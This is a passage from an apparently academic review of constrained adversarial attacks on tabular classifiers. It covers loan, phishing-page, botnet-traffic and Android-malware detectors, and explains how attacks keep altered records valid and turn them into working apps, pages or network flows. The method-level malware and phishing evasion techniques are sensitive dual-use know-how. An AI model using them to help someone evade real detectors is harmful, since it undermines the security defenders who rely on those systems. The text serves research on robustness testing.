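Chernikova and Oprea (2019), in *FENCE*, had already made recomputation the core of an attack. A tester sorts the features into families whose members must change together and picks one representative for each family. The attack takes a record, the gradients and these families, and repeats four steps:

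1. Find the modifiable feature with the largest gradient.
2. If it belongs to no family, change it alone and keep the result within the budget.
3. If it belongs to a family, change the representative and recompute the other members.
4. If the new record is too far from the original, halve the change to the representative and try again.

For loans, the amount could represent a family of features that includes the instalment. The attack would change the amount and recalculate the instalment from it, so every attempt would satisfy the formula that links them. Suppose the attack first cuts the amount by $1,000, to $9,000, which gives an instalment of $298.93. If that change exceeds the budget, it tries an amount of $9,500 and an instalment of $315.54 instead.

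Network statistics work in a similar way. Suppose a computer has made three connections that sent 100, 200 and 600 bytes. The record holds a total of 900, a minimum of 100 and a maximum of 600. If the attack adds a 50-byte connection, the total becomes 950 and the minimum becomes 50, while the maximum stays at 600. Other update rules cover ranges, ratios and one-hot categories.

On botnet traffic from the same source as the 360-rule dataset, Chernikova and Oprea's FENCE attack fooled their network on 99% of the records at an L2 distance of 16. Attacks that chose features at random did poorly. In one example, the whole change was 12 extra connections on a single port. These results show that many rules don't necessarily stop an attack that changes the features together from the start. They don't prove that FENCE would beat CAPGD, because the networks, budgets and rule lists differ.

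Someone has to define the families, their representatives and the update functions by hand for every new application. A feature that belongs to two families is hard to handle because the method assumes that each family can change independently of the rest.

In *Augmented Tabular Adversarial Evasion Attacks with Constraint Satisfaction Guarantees*, Alhussien, Agrawal and Aleroud (2025) present TCGE, an algorithm that can be added to an existing attack and applies the largest perturbation that breaks no rule. They combined it with white-box and black-box attacks in four fields and found that it added little running time. TCGE also did better than a specialised attack on constrained tables.

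Under a limit such as "open accounts ≤ total accounts", the attack can raise the number of open accounts until it equals the total. An equation is harder to satisfy. Changing only the amount would break the annuity formula, so the method has to change the instalment as well. Alhussien and colleagues say that TCGE covers non-linear rules and dependent features, and that it guarantees examples that are both valid and evasive. An algorithm can guarantee validity, if only by returning the original record, but it can't guarantee evasion for every record, because some may have no valid alteration within the budget that fools the model.

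### Projection with a logic solver

Another approach lets the attack finish, then repairs a record that breaks the rules using a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions. This resembles the Gurobi experiment, except that the solver may change only some of the features. The choice of those features largely determines whether the altered record still fools the model.

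Suppose a solver that knows the annuity formula is given the record with an amount of $9,500 and an instalment of $332.14. If it may change only the instalment, it returns $315.54 and keeps the lower amount. If it may change only the amount, it restores the original $10,000, which makes the record valid but undoes the attack.

In 2021, Sheatsley and colleagues used DPLL, a classic algorithm named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland. It tries a value for one open variable, works out what follows, and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. The input is an altered record and a set of clauses mined with Valiant's algorithm. The projection then runs as follows:

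1. If the record satisfies every clause, return it unchanged.
2. Otherwise, count for each feature how many clauses its current value satisfies.
3. Free the features with the lowest counts, up to a set share of all features, and fix the rest at their altered values.
4. Let DPLL fill in the free features so that every clause holds.

If the share in step 3 is too small, DPLL may find no solution, but if it is too large, the search takes longer and DPLL may overwrite the changes that fooled the model.

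Projection often failed on PGD's outputs. Sheatsley and colleagues suspected this was because PGD changes nearly every feature a little, so they designed an attack that changes only the most influential feature at each step. On phishing pages, 80% of its outputs satisfied the rules before projection, against 25% for PGD. Projection raised these figures to 100% and 60%. Yet for both attacks, 60% of all records ended up both valid and able to fool the model, so producing more valid records did not by itself produce more successes.

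CaFA, the attack by Ben-Tov and colleagues, improves both halves of the process. Its gradient stage, TabPGD, scales each step to the feature's range and rounds integer features to whole numbers. For a categorical feature, it adds up the gradients over all steps so far and switches to the value with the largest total, so a card's type is always a single value, such as Visa or Mastercard. An optional extension reruns the attack up to 30 times, each time freezing the feature that contributed least, which cut the number of changed features by as much as half.

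CaFA then uses the solver Z3 for projection. It frees the least constrained features, using a binary search between none and half of the features to find the smallest number that allows a solution. On the phishing pages, with rules mined by Valiant's algorithm, 77.7% of its records were both valid and misclassified before projection, and 87.6% were afterwards. With denial constraints and ordinary neural networks, it found more valid adversarial examples than C-PGD or MOEVA, a search-based attack, on all three datasets tested. It ran about as fast as PGD, although the solver was still a bottleneck.

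CaFA's weak point is the mining of the rules. Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) left it out of their tests in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, reporting that it can't be applied when there are too many constraints because it relies on the mining program FastADC. Their three datasets have only 9, 14 and 31 hand-written rules, so the problem is probably the number of possible rules that FastADC must consider. Ben-Tov and colleagues, who developed CaFA, note that FastADC's running time grows exponentially with the number of conditions it can combine. They used datasets with 10 to 13 features, while Djilani and colleagues used datasets with 28, 63 and 186. CaFA's other stages don't depend on FastADC, so a tester whose table has many features could write the rules by hand and still use the solver.

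### Evolutionary search

Gradients are no help with a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. Its output jumps from one value to another and is flat in between. MOEVA, published alongside C-PGD under the name MoEvA2, needs only the model's predicted probabilities. It treats the task as three quantities to minimise:

- the predicted probability of the class the tester wants to avoid, such as "will default";
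- the distance from the original record;
- the sum of the rule penalties, as in C-PGD.

The search starts with a population of identical copies of the original record, because that record already obeys the rules. In each generation, it creates new records by combining pairs of existing ones, taking some values from each. It then changes a few values at random, leaving immutable features alone and keeping each value within its feature's range. Finally, it selects which records to keep.

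It doesn't add the three quantities into one score for this. It prefers records that no other record *dominates*, meaning that no other is at least as good on all three counts and better on one. Suppose the population contains these altered loans:

| Record | Predicted risk of default | Distance | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0.30 | 5 |
| B | 45% | 0.20 | 0 |
| C | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |

B dominates C, so C will probably drop out. Neither A nor B dominates the other, so both can stay. A is invalid, but its values may be useful when combined with those of a valid record.

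In tests by Simonetto and colleagues, MOEVA succeeded on 97.5% of the loan records and all of the botnet records, while C-PGD succeeded on 9.85% of the loan records and none of the botnet records. Against random forests, MOEVA succeeded on 5% to 42% of records, depending on the dataset. One likely reason for its success is that it can work around a difficult rule. For example, it can keep the annuity formula satisfied by leaving the amount and the instalment alone and changing other fields.

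The search is slow, and running it for longer doesn't always help. Against one network trained on loan data, MOEVA's success rate peaked at 100 generations and then fell. Simonetto and colleagues suspected that the algorithm was discarding successful records because it could keep only some of the undominated ones. With a population ten times larger, the success rate rose steadily, but the run took 3.4 times as long.

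Language models offer another way to search without gradients. *T-LARA*, a thesis from Virginia Tech, uses a group of language-model agents to test classifiers for security data. The agents first estimate how hard each feature is to change, partly from what they find on the web. A generator agent then proposes alterations that are easy to make and respect the rules.

### Gradients first, search second

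CAPGD is fast and MOEVA is thorough, and each finds examples that the other misses. In one comparison, 477 records fell to CAPGD but not to MOEVA or a third attack, and 953 fell only to MOEVA. The Constrained Adaptive Attack, or CAA, therefore runs them in turn:

1. Set aside the records that the model already gets wrong.
2. Run CAPGD on the rest.
3. Keep each result that obeys the rules, fools the model and stays within the budget.
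4. Run MOEVA on the records for which CAPGD failed, and apply the same three checks.

Simonetto and colleagues compared CAA with earlier attacks on four datasets: phishing addresses, Lending Club loans, botnet traffic and the survival of intensive care patients. They trained five types of neural network on each dataset and let the attacks alter each record by an L2 distance of up to 0.5. The table gives robust accuracy averaged over the five networks, and a lower figure means a stronger attack. An invalid record counts as a failed attack. BF* is an older search method that handles categories but not relations between features.

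| Dataset | No attack | C-PGD | BF* | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses | 93.4% | 91.4% | 92.7% | 34.3% | 34.8% | 27.6% |
| Loans | 67.7% | 67.7% | 50.9% | 18.3% | 18.4% | 12.9% |
| Botnet traffic | 95.9% | 95.9% | 79.2% | 95.9% | 65.1% | 65.1% |
| Intensive care | 76.5% | 75.5% | 73.3% | 47.3% | 53.8% | 45.2% |

CAA matched or beat every other attack in 19 of the 20 combinations of dataset and network. In the remaining one, BF* did better by 0.6 percentage points but took more than three times as long.

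Running times differed far more. Averaged in the same way, and depending on the dataset, CAPGD took 3 to 6 seconds, MOEVA 61 to 113 seconds, CAA 37 to 128 seconds, and BF* from two minutes to almost an hour. CAA saves the most time where CAPGD succeeds often. Against one loan model, it took 10 seconds, compared with 50 for MOEVA. On the botnet data, the gradient stage achieves nothing, so CAA takes up to 16% longer than MOEVA alone.

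The botnet average combines very different results. CAA fooled one network on every record and two others on none. Some of the apparent resistance came from stopping the search early. A network called RLN still classified 94.0% of the botnet records correctly after 100 generations of MOEVA, but only 24.1% after 200 and none after 1,000. The accuracy of two of the five networks hardly changed even after 1,000 generations. A tester who sees an attack fail should therefore run a longer search before trusting the model.

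A larger perturbation budget didn't always help the attack on the loan data, even though it includes every record that a smaller one allows. For one network, robust accuracy fell from 7.9% to 2.2% when the budget doubled to 1.0, then rose to 7.1% at a budget of 5.0. CAA evidently missed examples that the larger budget allowed. Simonetto and colleagues warn that range rules and relations can contradict each other, which may lead the attack to invalid records when the budget is large.

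### Generative models

All of these attacks start from scratch for every record. An attack can do most of its computation in advance by using a generative model, which learns to produce new data resembling its training data. *Deep Generative Models as an Adversarial Attack Strategy for Tabular Machine Learning* (2024) adapts four such models to tables, with the aim of producing records that satisfy the rules, change the classifier's prediction and stay close to the original. A repair layer then adjusts each output until it satisfies the rules.

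*Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data Using Generative Models* gives two reasons for this design. The trained model can produce an adversarial example in a single step, and the repair guarantees validity, which a penalty alone may not. A valid record can still fail as an attack, however, because the repair can change it in a way that restores the correct answer. Repair layers also often require linear rules, and the annuity formula is linear in the amount but not in the rate or the term.

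CARDIFF uses a generative model for the repair itself. Dogoulis, Bernier and colleagues (2025), in *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories*, start from a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from data and so tends to move an odd record towards more typical ones. The attack alternates between two stages:

1. Take several PGD steps to raise the classifier's loss.
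2. Take several denoising steps. After each one, move the record a little in the direction that reduces Φ, the sum of the squared rule violations.

The correction towards obeying the rules is larger when the denoising step already moves the record in that direction and smaller when it moves the record the other way. The method needs smooth rules, so a rule such as "if http, then a slash" would first need a smooth approximation. It also needs to start from a record reasonably close to the real data, or it can settle on one that still breaks the rules.

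On the loan data, with six relations between features, the results were:

| Attack | Robust accuracy | Rule violation Φ |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 46.6% | 29.9 |
| C-PGD | 51.4% | 14.3 |
| CAPGD | 30.8% | 157.8 |
| CARDIFF | 39.8% | 1.8 |

CARDIFF came much closer to obeying the rules than the other attacks, and only CAPGD fooled the model more often. But Φ measures the size of the violations, not the share of valid records, so much of CAPGD's figure could come from a few records with very large errors, and CARDIFF's records could still contain many small ones. The robust accuracy column also seems to count invalid records as successful attacks, since plain PGD scores so well. To compare CARDIFF with CAA, Dogoulis and colleagues would need to report how many of CARDIFF's records both satisfy every rule and fool the model.

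## From a valid record to a working file, web page or network flow

The attack algorithms described so far all output a list of numbers. To get past a malware scanner, though, an attacker has to send an app, and a program on the defender's side computes the numbers from it. The attacker therefore needs an app that produces the right numbers, and such an app may not exist even if the record passes every rule the researchers wrote down.

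A record can pass every rule and still match no real page because the rules are incomplete. Suppose a phishing detector records the number of links on a page and the percentage that lead to other sites, and an attack returns 40 links and 24%. Both values are within range, and few rule sets would check one against the other. But 9 external links out of 40 would be 22.5% and 10 would be 25%, so no page can have this record.

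Better rules don't always help, though. An attack could alter a malicious app's record until it matches that of a calculator app. The record would be valid, but it would describe a harmless app. *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (Berger, Dvir and colleagues, 2022) gives a less extreme example, a feature that is 1 if an app uses a certain sensor. An attack can set it to 0, which is a valid value, but stopping the real app from using the sensor may disable its malicious part.

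### The inverse feature-mapping problem

Much of the field's vocabulary for this gap comes from Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. The problem space contains the real objects, such as apps or web pages, and the feature space contains the vectors. A *feature mapping* φ is the function that turns an object z into its vector x:

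φ(z) = x.

For a malware detector, φ is the program that opens an app's file and notes what it contains.

Computing an app's feature vector with φ is easy, but an attacker who has found a promising vector x + δ wants to go from the vector back to an app, and there is usually no way to do that. This is called the *inverse feature-mapping problem*. Many different apps can share one vector, because the detector doesn't record everything about them, and some vectors match no app.

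The difficulty of turning altered features back into a working object hardly affects attacks on photographs. A neural network computes its internal features from the pixels, and although nobody can invert that computation, an attacker can follow the gradient back through it to learn how to change each pixel. Attackers can't do this with software. DREBIN, a well-known detector of Android malware, represents an app as a vector of 1s and 0s that record whether the app contains each permission, web address or program component. Because each of these is either present or absent, there is no gradient to follow from the vector back to the file.

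Pierazzi and colleagues describe two ways to search despite this. In a problem-driven search, the attacker alters the object itself, at first randomly, and learns from the model's responses which alterations help. In a gradient-driven search, the attacker uses the gradient to find the most useful features, then looks for alterations to the object that roughly produce them. In both searches, the attacker knows the final vector only after computing it from the altered object.

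### Four requirements

An altered object has to do more than fool the model. Write T for a sequence of alterations and T(z) for the result. Pierazzi and colleagues set four requirements and argue that anyone designing an attack should define all of them in advance:

- *Available transformations.* The attacker may use only alterations from a stated set. Someone altering an app may be able to add code but not remove any safely. In an image file, every pixel must remain a whole number from 0 to 255.
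- *Preserved semantics.* The altered object must still do what the original did. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so the definition relies on a suite of tests, and z and T(z) count as equivalent if they give the same result on every test.
- *Plausibility.* A person who inspects the altered object must take it for a normal app, page or picture. This is hard to automate, and researchers have often asked experts to judge.
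- *Robustness to preprocessing.* Cleaning steps that involve no machine learning must not undo the attack. In symbols, A(T(z)) = T(z) for every cleaning step A that the attacker expects.

An object that meets the first two requirements is realizable. The fourth requirement had received less attention in work on malware. Grosse and colleagues, for example, had evaded an Android detector by adding single lines to the file in which an app declares its permissions and components. The app kept working, but a simple program that deletes unused permissions would have reversed the change. Another attack, on a detector of malicious PDF files, depended heavily on whether a file contained font objects, which has little to do with whether the file is malicious. Developers tend to remove such accidental features when they improve a model, so an attack that relies on them may soon stop working.

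Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025) published an extended version under the same title in *ACM Transactions on Privacy and Security*. It replaces the conference paper's requirement of robustness to preprocessing with "absent artifacts". The conference paper used "artifacts" to mean the traces an alteration leaves in a program, such as added instructions that do nothing. The two requirements overlap because a cleaning program can delete traces it recognises, but a trace can also reveal an attack without being deleted. The extended version uses a different dataset, 150,000 apps from 2016 and 2018, and adds a study of adversarial training. *REPLICANT* (2026), a study of how to evade and harden malware detectors, still uses the original four requirements, with robustness to preprocessing as the fourth.

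### Side-effect features

An attacker who wants to add one feature to an app usually has to insert code, which needs other code to work. Suppose a detector adds up the weights of an app's features and flags the app if the total is above zero. The attacker's app sends text messages and reads the phone's identification number. The attacker wants to add only one harmless-looking feature, the address of a weather service.

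| Feature | Weight | Original | Aimed at | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends text messages | +1.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reads the phone's identification number | +0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Contains the weather service's address | −2.0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Opens network connections | +0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Has a settings screen | −0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | | **1.8** | **−0.2** | **0.2** |

The vector that the attacker aimed at has a total of −0.2 and would pass as benign. But the weather code opens a network connection and comes with a settings screen, so the real app scores 0.2 and the detector still flags it. Pierazzi and colleagues call these extra changes *side-effect features* and write them as η:

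φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η.

Here δ is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) and η is (0, 0, 0, 1, 1). Side effects depend on what the inserted code requires, not on the gradient, so they can help or hurt the attacker. The settings screen helps slightly. Side effects also vary with the app. If the original app had already opened network connections, the same insertion would have lowered its total by 2.1 instead of 1.6.

The effect resembles the projection step in PGD, except that PGD can calculate where the record will end up because its allowed set has a simple shape. No formula describes the set of vectors that belong to working apps, so the attacker has to build the app and check the resulting vector, or estimate the side effects from earlier builds. Aiming well past the decision boundary leaves some room for error. In the example, a second insertion that lowered the total by another 0.5 would have been enough.

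### When a real attack must exist

Pierazzi and colleagues prove two results relating attacks on vectors to attacks on objects. One, the *necessary* condition, is that a real attack can exist only if some vector fools the model while obeying the feature-space rules. Those rules follow from the four requirements, so any object that meets the requirements has a vector that obeys the rules. If the object also fools the model, its vector is a successful attack in feature space.

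A defender can use this result in reverse, by proving that no permitted vector fools the model. No app would then fool it either, so there would be no need to build any for testing. This guarantee holds only if the rules permit every vector that an attacker can produce. It fails if a mined rule wrongly rejects genuine records, or if the attacker can exceed the perturbation budget ε that the evaluator chose. An attack algorithm's failure to find a permitted vector that fools the model does not prove that none exists.

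The *sufficient* condition also requires that, for every permitted perturbation, some sequence of alterations meets all four requirements and produces exactly that perturbation, with no side effects. Any successful vector then corresponds to an object the attacker can create. Images come close to meeting this condition because an attacker can set each pixel separately. Apps don't, although an attacker may be able to find a subset of features that can be changed exactly and search only among those.

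The sufficient condition requires far more than an attacker needs, since one working alteration is enough. Most attacks on software fall between the two conditions, because a successful feature vector exists but software that matches it exactly may not. The attacker can only find out whether a close match works by trying it.

### The Android experiment

Pierazzi and colleagues tried it on about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018, roughly one in ten of them malicious. They labelled the apps using VirusTotal, which runs a file through many antivirus scanners. An app counted as malware if at least four scanners flagged it and as benign if none did. They dropped apps flagged by one to three scanners.

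They trained two detectors, DREBIN and Sec-SVM, on two thirds of the apps. Sec-SVM is a hardened version of DREBIN that spreads its weights more evenly over the features, so an attacker has to change more of them. From the remaining apps, they attacked only the malware that each detector had caught, which was 5,330 apps for DREBIN and 4,108 for Sec-SVM.

The attack, which had white-box access to the detector, added pieces of code from benign apps to malicious ones. It estimated each piece's side effects beforehand so that it could choose pieces by their total effect on the score. The added code never runs, so the app should behave as before. In one setting, the attack stopped as soon as the detector classified the app as benign. In a more demanding one, it continued until the app's score was close to that of typical benign apps.

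The headline result is a success rate of 100% against both detectors in both settings. That figure leaves out the apps that the attack software failed to rebuild. Counting each of those as a failed attack gives lower rates:

| Detector | Barely benign | Clearly benign |
|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 89.5% | 85.0% |
| Hardened version | 80.4% | 73.3% |

Pierazzi and colleagues attribute the failures to bugs in FlowDroid, the research tool they used to analyse and rebuild the apps, and not to any theoretical obstacle. It is therefore fair to report 100% as a result about the detectors, but the lower figures, which are still high, show what an attacker could have done with this software. Inserting the code was also quick, taking less than 100 seconds for most apps and never more than about 33 minutes.

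The hardened version did force the attack to switch on more features, but the apps that evaded it were much like those that evaded DREBIN in size and other general statistics, and most of them stayed within the normal range for benign apps. One inserted piece of code can switch on many features at once, so the number of changed features, the L0 norm, is a poor measure of the attacker's effort. Earlier tests had used such a norm to measure the hardened version's robustness, and Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that those tests overestimated it.

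The evidence for the other requirements is weaker. The main argument for plausibility is that the added code came from real apps, but no analyst inspected the results. To check that the altered apps still worked, the team installed and started them on an emulator, a program that imitates a phone.

### Does the altered app still do its job?

An altered malicious app may still start even though its malicious function no longer works. Malicious code often runs in the background without showing anything on the screen or writing to the log, so a test that opens the app and taps at random can easily miss the failure.

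Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026), in *DroidBreaker*, reviewed how altered apps were tested in ten earlier attacks on Android detectors. All ten checked that the altered app could be rebuilt, and two checked nothing else. Most of the others also installed or launched the app, sometimes by hand and on a few samples, and a few looked for particular messages in its log. None compared the system calls made by the original and altered apps, and none had published its testing code.

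DroidBreaker runs the original and altered versions of an app, records their logs and their calls to the operating system, and accepts the altered version only if these records match. This catches an app that opens normally but no longer sends the stolen data. It doesn't check code that neither version ran during the test, which is a limit of any definition of preserved behavior based on a suite of tests.

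The review found several ways in which earlier attacks broke apps. One tool inserted a web address into a storage slot that can't hold text, so the app couldn't be built or loaded. The same tool sometimes disguised a component without updating the parts of the app that referred to it, so the app crashed when it reached them. Attacks that transplant code from benign apps add a lot of supporting code with each piece, and the more pieces they add, the more often the rebuilt app is defective.

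Scano and colleagues put the attack by Pierazzi and colleagues in this last group and rate its share of working apps as low. This conflicts with the claim that code which never runs can't change what an app does, which holds only if the app survives being taken apart and put back together. Even in the original experiment, between 10.5% and 26.7% of the rebuilds failed outright, depending on the detector and the setting. Scano and colleagues have a rival attack to promote, so one might discount their ratings a little, but their test is stricter than the ones it replaces. Pierazzi and colleagues had made the same complaint about an earlier attack by Yang and colleagues, which broke most of the apps it altered.

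The earlier success rates were too high because they counted broken apps, but attacks that keep the app working also succeed. Under the stricter test, DroidBreaker still evaded four detectors at high rates, and its changes to apps roughly halved detections by the commercial scanners on VirusTotal.

The difference between vectors and working apps also matters for defence. Training a detector on altered vectors is much easier than training it on altered apps, and Berger and colleagues tested whether the easier method is good enough. They retrained one copy of a detector on vectors from a feature-space attack and another on apps they had altered, then attacked both copies with altered apps. They did this for DREBIN, a neural-network version of DREBIN, and MaMaDroid, a detector based on the order in which an app's functions call one another. The copies retrained on vectors did worse, and some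 gained no protection. The gap between the two kinds of training reached 96%. Retraining on apps altered by one attack sometimes also helped against other attacks that alter apps.

### Network traffic and who sets each feature

Network attackers have a further problem, because a flow record depends on the computers at both ends and the attacker controls only one of them. Li (2026), in *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers*, sorts the features of five public datasets by how much control the sender has over them. The sender directly controls how many packets and bytes to send and which TCP flags to set. It can shift rates and other aggregates, such as how often connections occur, only indirectly, by behaving differently for a while. It cannot control the other computer's replies, the delays on the way or anything that the monitoring system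 determines.

| Dataset | Features | Direct control | Indirect influence | No control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 41 | 20 | 9 | 12 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 41 | 15 | 11 | 15 |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 25 | 14 | 7 | 4 |
| RT-IoT2022 | 83 | 27 | 32 | 24 |
| HIKARI-2021 | 82 | 25 | 32 | 25 |

In the two largest records, the sender directly controls less than a third of the features, so no sender could carry out an attack that changes all 83 features of RT-IoT2022.

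Li's attack changes only the directly controllable features and freezes the others at their original values. Li reports that 0% of the altered records violate the constraints, but adds that this is true by construction, since the check only confirms that the frozen features did not change. Li also calls the restriction "necessary but not sufficient" for real traffic, because a packet count can become a fraction such as 12.4, related features can become inconsistent with one another, and nobody checked that the altered traffic would still carry out the intrusion.

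Inconsistency is a serious problem for a method that freezes features. Suppose a computer sends 1,000 bytes in 2 seconds, which is 4,000 bits per second. The attack raises the number of bytes to 1,100 but leaves the duration and rate unchanged. The rate should be 4,400 bits per second, so the record is now inconsistent. Freezing features that the other side sets can cause the same problem. A sender can't control the size of a server's reply, but the reply may still change when the request does.

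Freezing the byte rate is probably unnecessary. A sender who transmits more bytes in the same time also raises the rate, so a method that holds the rate fixed rules out a possible flow. Li's success rates include impossible records and leave out possible ones, so they could be too high or too low.

The comparison between detectors is more reliable, because every detector received the same altered records. Li generated more than 500,000 of them using a substitute model and tested them on seven large language models that read flow records as text, and on two conventional detectors. On all five datasets, the language models were easier to fool than the average of the two conventional detectors. Compared with LightGBM, one of those two, the language models were 7.2 times as vulnerable on RT-IoT2022 but less vulnerable on HIKARI-2021.

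Sorting features by hand takes expertise, and *NetDiffuser* (Kumar, Tayeen and colleagues, 2026) automates part of the work. Its algorithm looks for features that are relatively independent of the rest, because changing these should disturb a record least, and a diffusion model then generates the changes. The attack's success rate was up to 29.93% higher than those of attacks borrowed from image research. Choosing independent features helps keep a record consistent, but the server may set some of those features, and the sender may have no influence over them.

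Kumar and colleagues also work with flow records rather than packets. They give the average gap between sent packets as an example of a feature an attacker could alter. A sender can lengthen the gaps by waiting. If 11 packets have an average gap of 0.2 seconds, sending them takes 2 seconds, and with an average gap of 0.25 seconds it takes 2.5. An attacker who edits the record must therefore change the duration as well, whereas if the attacker delays the actual packets, the program that computes the record measures the new duration. Altering the packets, sending them and recomputing the record is therefore the more convincing test, though it takes more work and a separate tool for each kind of traffic.

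### From phishing records to real pages

A phisher is in a better position than the malware author or the network intruder, because the phisher writes the whole page. It also helps that many pages share the same record. Suppose 10 of a page's 40 links lead to other sites, and the attack requires a share of 40%. The phisher can redirect 6 of the existing internal links, making 16 out of 40, or add 10 new external ones, making 20 out of 50. If the record doesn't include the number of links, both pages match it on this feature, and the phisher can choose whichever does less damage to the rest of the page.

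Some records still don't correspond to any web page. Ben-Tov and colleagues give the example of a record with a value of 0.5 for whether the page uses an email link.

The CaFA paper tested whether better rules lead to more real pages by trying to build pages from altered phishing records. Records that came from the CaFA attack and satisfied the mined denial constraints could be turned into pages more successfully than those from earlier techniques. Records that satisfied the clauses from Valiant's algorithm often could not be turned into pages. This test is more direct evidence for denial constraints than the soundness and completeness scores, because it checks whether a page can be built, while the scores depend on a handful of reference rules. But it covers only web pages, which are unusually easy to edit. An attacker who applied the same rules to apps would still have to deal with side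 effects and keep the program running.

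## How often domain constraints occur and how often attacks break them

Loans, web pages and network flows all have rules, but these examples do not show how common such data is. Three quantities are easy to confuse: the share of deployed systems whose inputs must obey domain constraints, the number of rules in a typical dataset, and the share of an attack's outputs that break those rules. An attack could break the rules of botnet data every time even if hardly any company used similar data. Measuring how often an attack breaks the rules takes only a dataset, an attack and a list of rules, but counting constrained systems requires asking companies about models they mostly keep private.

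### How many systems have constraints

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* provides some indirect evidence. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry to find out whether the attacks that researchers study fit the systems that companies run. They recruited unpaid volunteers between April and July 2023 through personal contacts, social media and online communities. The anonymous questionnaire had 43 questions; 201 people answered all of them and 70 answered only some. Participants with several AI projects chose one to describe.

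When asked whether they worked with domain experts on their data, such as a doctor for a healthcare application, 37.8% of participants said yes, and another 4% wanted an expert but had not found one. For input size, 27.2% reported 10 to 100 features and 25.8% reported 100 to 1,000, so more than half worked with records about as long as those in the loan, phishing and botnet datasets. These percentages seem to include people who skipped the question. If so, the share with 10 to 1,000 features among those who answered is between 53% and 68%.

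Grosse and colleagues reasoned that if a project needs an expert, an attacker may also need specialist knowledge to work out which feature changes are possible. That is a sensible guess, but the true share of constrained systems could be higher or lower than 37.8%. A radiologist who labels X-ray images is a domain expert, yet no rule ties one pixel to another. Data can also have constraints when no expert is involved, since a developer can look up the annuity formula.

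The number of features is an even weaker indicator of whether a dataset has domain constraints. The survey paper lists MNIST, a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits, among the datasets with 100 to 1,000 features. Each picture has 784 pixels, and any combination of pixel values is a valid image.

The sample also has limits. About 77% of the participants' companies were headquartered in North America or Europe, and only 4.8% were in finance and insurance, where rules like the annuity formula are common. Grosse and colleagues put the margin of error at around 6%, but that calculation suits a random sample better than a sample of volunteers.

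For security, constraints matter most where outsiders can submit inputs. In the survey, 39.5% of participants said third parties could query their model, and 48.1% said they could not. Having a domain expert did not correlate significantly, in the statistical sense, with the number of queries allowed or with access to the model, so there is no sign that projects with experts are better protected from outsiders.

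The questionnaire also asked how easily participants could assess the quality of their training data. The answers spread out around the middle of a 100-point scale, and the researchers decided that they contained too little information to analyse. Otherwise, they might have given some indication of how many teams had rules for checking their data. The researchers called for more work on what domain constraints are like and how often they occur in practice. A survey to count them would have to ask directly whether any values in a record can be calculated from others and whether some combinations of values are impossible.

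### How many rules a dataset has

For individual datasets, there are exact counts. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Tabular Bench*, give these figures for the five datasets in their benchmark:

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Records | Features | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet traffic | Whether traffic comes from a botnet | 198,128 | 756 | 360 |
| Intensive care | Whether a patient survives | 91,713 | 186 | 31 |
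| Phishing addresses | Whether a web address is malicious | 11,430 | 63 | 14 |
| Loans | Whether a borrower repays | 1,220,092 | 28 | 9 |
| Windows programs | Whether a program is malware | 17,584 | 24,222 | 7 |

A dataset with few rules can still be hard to attack. The Windows programs dataset has the fewest rules in the benchmark, but Simonetto and colleagues call it the most challenging because it has so many features and each rule involves most of them. For example, 256 of the features give the share of each possible byte value in a file. These shares must add up to 1, so an attack that raises one has to lower at least one other.

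The counts also depend on how the data was prepared. The benchmark's overview gives the loan data 28 features and 9 rules, while its appendix describes 47 features and 10 rules. One-hot encoding probably explains the extra features. The raw loan data has 151 columns, and dropping a column also removes any rule that involves it. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* removed seven columns from its network data because each was nearly enough to predict the right answer by itself. Two of these were the standard deviation and the variance of packet length, so removing them also removed the rule that the variance is the square of the standard deviation.

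The number of rules can depend even more on how people find and write them. For the bank data that Ben-Tov and colleagues used, experts had written four rules, while the largest set of mined rules contained 3.5 million.

The five datasets show how much rule sets vary but not how common constraints are, because Simonetto and colleagues selected only datasets with relations between features. They also required public data from a real application, clear feature definitions and a task with two classes. Only five datasets met all these conditions, but that doesn't mean constraints are rare, because a dataset with many constraints could have been excluded for another reason, such as poor documentation.

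### How often attacks break the rules

Grini and colleagues measured this for seven well-known attacks on NSL-KDD, the dataset of network connections. They trained a neural network to recognise malicious connections and let each attack alter only malicious ones. The attacks differ in what they change:

- FGSM (the fast gradient sign method), its repeated version BIM, and PGD move every feature.
- JSMA changes only a few features, chosen for their influence on the model's output.
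- C&W, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, looks for the smallest change that fools the model.
- DeepFool heads for the nearest point at which the model's answer changes.
- ZOO needs no access to the model's gradients and estimates them from its outputs.

The researchers then passed the altered records through a filter. It first turns yes-or-no columns into whole numbers, then keeps only records that have one protocol and both a service and a connection status that can occur with that protocol. Up to 80.3% of an attack's outputs failed, and C&W produced the smallest share of invalid records. Grini and colleagues consider JSMA the most practical of the seven attacks for a real attacker, and PGD, FGSM and BIM less suitable because they change every feature.

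The result is close to the maximum of 82% that Sheatsley and colleagues reported in 2021. *A Deeper Analysis of Adversarial Examples in Intrusion Detection* checked the output of established attacks for consistency and also found a large proportion of invalid examples.

The rate also depends on the model under attack. PGD, FGSM, BIM and DeepFool produced no valid examples when Grini and colleagues used them against a convolutional network, a design that comes from image recognition. The rate of invalid examples can therefore exceed 80.3%.

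They also tested examples made for the first network on other models, before and after filtering. Their measure of an attack's effect is a percentage that they call severity. These are some of the results:

| Model | PGD before | PGD after | JSMA before | JSMA after | C&W before | C&W after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
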